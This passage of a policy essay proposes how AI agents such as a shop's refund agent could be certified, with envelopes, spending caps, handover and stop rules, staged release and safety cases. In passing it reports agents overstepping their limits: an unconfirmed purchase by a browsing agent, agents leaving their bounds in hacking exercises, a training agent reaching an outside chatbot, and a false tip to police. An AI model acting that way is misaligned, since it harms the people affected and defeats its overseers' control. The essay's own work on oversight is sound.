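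Such an agent also has no obvious equivalent of pulling over. A stationary car is usually less dangerous than a moving one. But suppose an agent is transferring 10,000 employees' pay records to a new system and becomes unsure after 6,000, the day before payday. If it stops, neither system can pay everyone, and if it goes on, it may corrupt the rest. Database engineers partly solved this problem long ago with transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. A developer can also arrange a task so that the irreversible steps come last. But an agent can't unsend an email, and it may not know which steps on an unfamiliar website are irreversible until it has taken them.

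The usual alternative to stopping is to ask a person. The remote assistant in Michigan had to answer one yes-or-no question and got it wrong. An office worker who approves an agent's requests all day, with less information than a video of a bus provides, will probably make similar mistakes.

Agent providers also get weaker feedback after release. Robotaxis drive on public streets, where police, bus cameras and journalists notice their errors, whereas Anthropic took more than two months to discover its agent's false tip to the Philadelphia police. A provider whose agent runs in thousands of companies may not know which tools each has connected. It can withdraw a model from everyone, but it has no map from which to remove a hazard, as a robotaxi operator can remove a flooded road.

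### The case for narrow agents

Supporters of certification can reply that nobody certified cars for all open conditions either. The EU began in 2022 with set areas, fixed routes and car parks, and Waymo chooses where its cars operate. An agent with a few tools and one company's records can also have limits, and some are harder to break than those placed on cars. A car can drive into fog by mistake, but an agent whose software gives it no way to send money abroad can't do so even if it misjudges its situation. Agents doing narrow tasks can often stop without serious harm, too. A refund agent can leave a claim open for a person, and a day's delay is a minor inconvenience for the customer.

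This reply seems right for conditions that software can enforce, but it works less well for conditions that depend on meaning. The school-bus fault appeared on ordinary streets inside Waymo's chosen area, and an update to the car's own software caused it. A narrow envelope reduces the number of unknown hazards but doesn't eliminate them, so approving a narrow agent would still depend on having someone who watches for the rest and has the authority to shrink the envelope the same day.

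A provider could also apply for separate approvals for separate uses of one general-purpose agent, much as a robotaxi company expands city by city. Each approval could then have its own conditions and its own way for the agent to stop. Tasks that nobody had described would remain uncertified, but the ability to take on such tasks is much of what customers pay for.

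## What could a certificate for an agent cover?

An authority that approves agents one use at a time has to decide what each certificate covers, what to claim in it, how strong the evidence must be and what ends the approval. Utah's trials of prescribing software and the release procedures of AI companies have begun to test some of these choices.

### A model or a configuration

The same language model can draft an email for an employee to read or send the email itself. Brinsa argues that a single approval for both would hide the decision that created the risk. If a draft contains another customer's address, the employee can delete the address before sending the email. An agent that sends the email itself has already disclosed the address, and it may then act on the recipient's reply.

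The two uses also need different tests. An assessor can examine a drafting agent by reading its drafts. For a sending agent, the assessor must also check whom it writes to, what it attaches, whether it sends a message twice after an ambiguous error, and how it handles replies. So a good result on drafting is only part of the evidence needed to certify an agent for sending.

Experiments support certifying the whole configuration rather than the model alone. In Anthropic's replays of an attack on a real company, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead about two-thirds of the time, but never when a note from the operator forbade access. Rabanser and colleagues tested their models with only one set of surrounding software per benchmark, and warn that reliability could be quite different with other software.

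Utah has approved AI systems for specific medical tasks. In January 2026 the state let an AI system from Doctronic renew prescriptions. This permission does not cover first prescriptions, according to *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles. An AI system from another company, Nolla Health, began writing first prescriptions in October under a separate agreement that covers only acne.

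Tests of the model alone are still useful. If a model tends to invent the result of a failed tool call, it will probably do so in many configurations, and a provider can measure this once for all its customers. But only a test of the shop's own configuration can show what the agent does with the shop's tools and limits.

### Rates, limits and promises to stop

A certificate could state a failure rate, such as "the agent decides wrongly in at most one case in 1,000". A developer can support such a claim with a random sample of real cases, but the sample no longer supports the claim once cases come from a different source. A failure rate also doesn't measure how serious the failures are. Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). At that rate, 10,000 prescription renewals would produce 100 disagreements. Some might be harmless choices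 between similar treatments and some might be the physician's mistake, but one could be a dangerous combination of drugs.

A certificate could instead guarantee a limit on the worst harm an agent can do, for example through a payment program that caps payments. Such a limit holds even when the agent misunderstands the case, but it covers only the harms that somebody listed.

The third possible claim is that the agent will stop and hand over to a person when conditions look unfamiliar. This comes closest to dealing with unforeseen conditions, but it depends on the agent, or software around it, detecting them.

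The three claims fail in different circumstances, so a certificate should contain all of them. For example, a change in the shop's records can make the failure rate wrong, and the agent may not notice the change, but the spending limit can still hold.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

The simplest detector checks each input against a list of the inputs used in testing. If the developer tested the refund agent on nine tracking statuses, ordinary software can stop every case with a different status before the agent interprets it. But the software can't detect when a familiar status has a new meaning.

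A statistical detector can pick up less obvious differences. It turns each case into a set of numbers, finds the most similar cases in the test set, and raises an alarm if even those are too far away. Someone must choose the distance that counts as too far. A shorter distance catches more unfamiliar cases but interrupts more ordinary ones.

Let *u* be the share of cases that are unfamiliar, *d* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of ordinary cases that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are genuine is

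*ud* / (*ud* + (1 − *u*)*f*)

In an invented example, 1% of a shop's cases are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the familiar cases. In 10,000 cases, it raises 80 genuine alarms and 495 false ones, and misses 20 unfamiliar cases. Only about one alarm in seven is genuine, so whoever receives the alarms may soon start to dismiss them.

Another approach is to ask the agent how confident it is. This helps with handover only if the agent is less confident when it fails than when it succeeds. An agent that succeeds in 80% of cases and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a shop could not use its reported confidence to choose which cases to check. Rabanser and colleagues also measured how often the agent reported higher confidence for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure. On the general-assistant tasks in GAIA,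 newer models were not noticeably better on this measure, and some of the latest were worse.

The agent was also asked for its rating only after it had finished. A shop that used the same method would learn of the agent's doubts after the refund had gone out. The shop would instead have to ask for a rating before each payment, and test whether ratings given at that point were any better.

Miss rates vary greatly with the kind of change and what the agent was trained on. The small model that Lv and colleagues trained went from missing almost every impossible task to missing almost none, but only when its training included fatal errors.

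Testers can't measure a single miss rate for all unfamiliar conditions, because they can count misses only for changes they have thought of. An assessor can state a rate for each listed change and should give no rate for any others.

### From an alarm to a safe handover

An alarm prevents harm only if something stops the agent in time. On 20 September 2026, an agent that OpenAI was training sent questions to an outside chatbot through an unintended connection. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report by the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞. OpenAI now has a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An agent that issues one refund a minute could issue 150 in two and a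 half hours, but at most one in 35 seconds. A certificate should therefore set a maximum time from alarm to stop, and the assessor should rehearse the stop.

The person who takes over needs the customer's message, the records the agent read, and a list of what it has already done. Without that list, they might pay a refund the agent has already sent. They also need a source of information other than the agent's summary.

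### Actions that cannot be undone

A failure rate that is acceptable for reversible actions may be unacceptable for permanent ones. If an agent handles 100 cases a day for a shop and fails in one of every 1,000, about 36 cases go wrong each year. The shop can correct mistaken refusals, but it can't recover customer records that the agent has permanently deleted.

The deployer can remove such actions from the agent's permissions, require a person to approve them, or delay them. If a program holds each outgoing payment for 24 hours, the shop has that long to notice a fault and cancel the payment. A program outside the model should enforce these limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A confirmation step that relies on the agent to ask offers little protection when the agent has misjudged its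 situation.

For losses of money, a cap gives a bound that does not depend on any failure rate. If the agent can pay out at most *C* a day and the shop takes at most *T* days to notice a fault and stop it, the loss cannot exceed

*C* × *T*

If payments are capped at £2,500 a day and the shop notices wrong payments within three days, it can lose at most £7,500 to them. This limit holds only if the payment company interprets amounts the same way the program does.

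### Where to set the threshold

Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter requirements for agents that act with less human review. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they would not accept it as an autonomous system. They suggest that an organisation set minimum scores for consistency and predictability before moving a customer-service agent from a pilot into normal use.

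Suppose a shop will accept one wrong email in 1,000 reaching a customer. If the agent sends its own emails, it can make at most one error in 1,000, and the developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show this with 95% confidence (the rule of three). If an employee reads every draft and catches four errors in five, the agent can make five errors in 1,000, and about 600 trials without a failure are enough. But if the employee gets tired and catches only two in five, the developer needs about 1,800. An assessor could measure the employee's catch rate by adding a few deliberately wrong drafts to the queue.

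Severe harm needs its own threshold. Rabanser and colleagues, who leave safety out of their overall reliability score, treat any deterioration in it as a separate, hard constraint. Their safety score is

1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

where a minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a moderate one 0.5 and a severe one 1. Because this formula averages severity, it can still hide rare but severe harm. An agent with minor violations in 4% of runs scores 0.99, and so does one with severe violations in 1% of runs. A certificate should count severe violations separately instead of relying on this score.

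Even an agent that completes 3,000 trials without a severe violation could still commit up to about 36 a year at this shop. The shop needs a software barrier against any harm it could not tolerate even once.

Whoever sets the threshold should publish it along with the range of cases it applies to, as Levy and Perl propose, so that others can repeat the test.

### What reopens an approval

Brinsa argues that an approval should reopen when someone discovers that a supposedly contained agent can reach the open internet, even if the model has not changed. The rule on substantial modifications in EU law covers only changes to the system itself. For an agent, the list of triggers should also include changes in its surroundings:

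| Change | What the assessor repeats |
|---|---|
| A new version of the model | All the tests |
| A new tool, or a higher limit on an existing one | Tasks that could use it, including in combination with other tools |
| Edited instructions | A fixed set of several hundred cases |
| A new returns policy or payment interface | The cases it affects, before the agent works under it |
| A new group of customers, such as another country | A fresh random sample, with a person approving every decision at first |
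| A serious incident or near miss | The failed case and variations on it |

The shop should compare each new version with the one the assessor originally approved. If it compares each version only with the previous one, ten small declines may go unnoticed.

Another company may change something without telling the shop, so the shop also needs regular checks. Rabanser and colleagues recommend rerunning tests periodically to detect silent declines in performance. The shop could also have its program send £1 to the shop's own account each morning. If only a penny arrived, the shop would know the payment company had started reading pounds as pence, and could stop the agent before it paid any customers.

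Incident reports can supply new tests. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI tested revised safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had previously taken misaligned actions. The revised safeguards caught far more of those actions. This is good evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the known failures, but weaker evidence about new ones, because the company revised the safeguards after seeing the situations it replayed.

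Reports should include near misses. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says it investigates every broken safeguard, whether or not anyone suffered harm. It should also be clear who receives the reports. Lehane (2026), an OpenAI executive, proposes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that developers promptly notify organisations whose protected systems a model has entered without permission. A certificate could require similar notice to customers whose claims the agent has mishandled, and to other shops that use the same configuration.

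### Release in stages

Nolla Health's prescribing pilot is a working example of staged release. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts one year and covers creams and other treatments applied to the skin. The AI can choose only from a short list. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review: a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made, up to the 500th patient, and from then on checks a weekly sample.

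During the first stage, the physician can prevent harm by catching an error before the patient receives anything. These checks also provide evidence about the error rate. If the physician finds no errors in 100 prescriptions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. After 500 without an error, the bound is about 0.6%. Both bounds assume that the physician notices every error and that later patients resemble the earlier ones.

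The weekly sample is meant to catch later problems, and a larger sample would catch them sooner on average. Suppose the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week. If a new fault affects 2% of prescriptions, each week's sample has a 33% chance of including it, so the physician will find it after about three weeks on average. A fault that affects one prescription in 1,000 would take about 50 weeks to find, almost the whole pilot.

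The number of patients should not be the only condition for moving to the next stage. A refund agent that started in June, for example, might complete its first 500 cases before the January rush of gift returns. An authority also needs to decide how many errors would delay the move, and how many would send the system back to full review.

Utah does not regard these agreements as certificates. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy states that such an agreement "does not constitute an endorsement or approval" of the company's technology. The state temporarily relaxes a rule for one product and collects evidence, and the agency that regulates the industry must consent, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* explains that the terms can include compensation for users, time to correct a breach, and fines. An agent's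 certificate could borrow the compensation clause, so that customers are compensated for mistakes the shop learns from.

OpenAI also releases models in stages. A model moves from isolated research to use by staff and then to the public, and must pass a safety review before each move. The reviewers examine the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI can withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. Use by staff provides evidence from real work, but staff may not represent customers well. For example, Anthropic's vending-machine agent did much better in the company's own offices than at a newspaper.

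### Safety cases for agents

A safety case could combine all this evidence. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that it can handle refund requests at one shop without unacceptable harm to customers. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the agent cannot pay more than £100 on an order, that it rarely refuses a valid request, and that the shop will find and correct wrong refusals. Each needs different evidence, such as a proof about the payment program for the first, a random sample of cases for the second, and a rehearsal of the appeal process for the third.

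The argument would also list its assumptions, and someone would need to monitor each one. If the claim about refusals depends on the tracking record showing where a parcel is, the warehouse manager should have to report any change in how staff fill in that record. This replaces a vague duty to check the environment with specific questions for specific people. But the list will be incomplete, because people rarely write down assumptions that seem obvious.

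Safety cases have gained ground in AI policy over two years. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments consider using them to check compliance with future rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed the protections the company relies on: model alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. A safety case could include evidence that each protection works.

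A company's safety case for a model does not show that a shop's refund agent built on that model is safe. The shop could use it as evidence for one part of its own safety argument, but would have to supply the rest of the argument itself.

### A specimen certificate

A certificate for the refund agent might look like this. The figures are invented.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Configuration | One named version of the model, with its instructions, tools and payment program |
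| Envelope | One shop and one payment company; orders up to £200; customers who write in English; the returns policy of 1 December 2026 |
| Permissions | Read orders and tracking records; message customers; refund to the original card; issue vouchers. The agent cannot change payment details or close a refused claim |
| Spending cap | £100 per order for refunds and vouchers together; £2,500 a day in total. The payment program enforces both |
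| Test evidence | Two wrong decisions in 3,000 randomly chosen real cases, so at most 0.21% wrong with 95% confidence while cases come from the same source. No false statements about payments in 300 runs of each of ten listed changes |
| Conditions for handover | An unknown status, a tool that still fails after two retries, a claim above £100, or an objection from the customer |
| Conditions for stopping all refusals | 20 refusals in a day, or three refusals overturned in a week |
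| Stages | A person approves the first 300 decisions, reviews the next 700 within a day, then checks 50 a week. More than one wrong decision at either of the first two stages halts the expansion |
| Reopening | Any change in the configuration, policy, payment interface or customer group; a failed daily test payment; any payment above the cap |
| Expiry | 12 months |

Refused claims stay open for 30 days so the shop can correct them. The cap covers refunds and vouchers together because an agent with separate limits could use both on one complaint.

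### When the warehouse changes a word

One Monday, the warehouse starts to mark returned parcels as "delivered". The shop handles 100 claims a day, and the agent normally refuses 10 of them. Another 20 come from customers who have returned their goods and are waiting for their money. The agent reads "delivered", concludes that these customers still have the goods, and refuses all 20 claims.

From that morning, about 20% of the agent's decisions are wrong, while the certificate says at most 0.21%. Unless a customer objects, no case meets the conditions for handover, because "delivered" is a known status, the tools work, and the claims are small. The reopening triggers don't apply either, since nobody has told the shop about the change and the test payment arrives in full. The spending cap still holds, but it can't catch this error because the agent is paying out too little.

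The count of refusals reveals the problem. The agent is now on course for about 30 refusals that day, so it reaches 20 about two-thirds of the way through the claims. By then it has wrongly refused about 13 customers. The payment program then stops passing on refusals, and a person takes over. Because the 13 claims are still open, the shop can pay them the next day. In normal conditions, if refusals are independent, the count would reach 20 by chance on only about one day in 500.

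The result is less reassuring if only one small depot changes its label and the agent wrongly refuses three customers a day. The daily count would reach 20 only about once in 50 days. But if one in three of these customers objects and a person overturns those refusals, the third reversal comes on the third day, after the agent has wrongly refused about nine customers. The six who didn't object will get their money only if the shop reviews its refused claims.

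The appeals also depend on what the person checks. If they see "delivered" in the same tracking record, they may confirm the refusal. The certificate should therefore require them to check another source, such as a photograph of the parcel or a call to the warehouse.

These measures work even if nobody foresaw the new label, because they respond to its consequences. They limit the harm to a delay for a small number of people. They suit a shop where refusals are frequent, visible and reversible. They are less suited to an agent that makes one large decision a month, because there is no daily count to watch.

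### Cost and the number of configurations

Certification could take too much time for small shops. Suppose a shop handles ten claims a day and an employee needs five minutes for each. Checking an agent on 300 of the shop's own cases would take the employee 25 hours, as long as handling a month's claims by hand. If the provider replaced the model every two months and the shop repeated the check each time, the checks would take up half the time that the agent saves.

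The provider could do most of the testing once, for a standard configuration, and keep that version available for a year. Each shop would then check only its own policy, records and appeal process. A very small shop could accept a higher failure rate and rely on a low cap, review of every refusal, and easy correction. Lehane proposes applying frontier safety rules only to a few well-resourced laboratories. That would spare small developers, but it would not reduce a shop's cost of checking the agent it buys.

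There may also be too many configurations to test. Ten optional tools can form 1,024 combinations, which would require about three million trials at 3,000 per combination. A provider could offer only four fixed sets of tools and test those with 12,000 trials. Even then, removing a tool from an approved set might not be safe. In the 2026 hacking exercises, agents went outside their limits after the intended way of finishing the task disappeared. A refund agent without its refund tool might similarly try to settle claims with vouchers.

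### Envelopes that are too narrow

An agent can be useful even if it hands over many cases, though a narrow envelope could leave it with little to do. If the refund agent can handle only 60 of the shop's 100 daily claims, an employee has to handle the other 40. At five minutes each, those take three hours and 20 minutes, compared with eight hours and 20 minutes for all 100. The shop can extend the envelope as evidence accumulates.

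A certificate that lists tasks works less well for a general-purpose assistant, because it excludes everything else customers might want the assistant to do. The deployer could let the assistant read and draft freely, but separately certify each kind of action that affects other people or can't be undone. The assistant could then still do much of what customers want, but it would ask for approval more often.

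### Permanent private negotiation

If every update reopens an approval, the provider and the assessor may negotiate constantly. Brinsa warns that "dynamic certification" will amount to private negotiation unless a major increase in autonomy triggers an independent assessment under criteria published in advance.

Existing arrangements give some grounds for this concern. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company, under agreements with OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. A developer that grants access voluntarily can decide how much to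 grant.

Public rules could limit what the parties negotiate. In September, Lehane endorsed two bills that California's legislature had passed and sent to the governor. One would create a process for designating qualified, independent assessors, and the other would set independence and transparency standards for AI auditors. Neither kind of rule limits how many wrong refusals a shop may make, so an authority would still have to publish thresholds, reopening triggers and the reasons for any exception.

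Some negotiation over a certificate's terms is unavoidable, because shops differ and assessors learn from incidents. A public register could list the conditions each certificate currently covers, the agent version tested and every change to the terms. Competing providers could then see whether the assessor had accepted weaker evidence from someone else, and customers could check whether a shop was using its agent as approved.
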